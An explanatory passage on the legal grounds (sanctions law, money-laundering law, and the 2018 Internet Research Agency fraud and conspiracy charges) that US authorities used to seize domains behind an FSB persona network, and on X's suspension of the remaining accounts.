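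The FSB was under US sanctions, so its use of the two domains violated the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president prohibit dealings with sanctioned foreigners. The payments for the domains also broke money-laundering law. The department obtained court orders on these grounds to seize both domains and search the accounts. The offence would have been much the same whatever the FSB had used the domains for.

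This approach worked because the operator was a sanctioned foreign agency that bought services in the United States. If an unsanctioned company had run the same personas, neither ground would have applied. Prosecutors can look for other offences, as they did in February 2018 when they charged the Internet Research Agency and its staff. The main charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the agencies that oversee foreign involvement in politics. Some defendants were also charged with wire and bank fraud and with stealing real Americans' identities. None of these charges depended on automation, so they could apply to accounts that people ran by hand.

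Seizing the domains stopped the operators from using those email addresses to open or recover accounts, but it did not remove any accounts from X. The company itself suspended the remaining accounts for breaking its terms of service.
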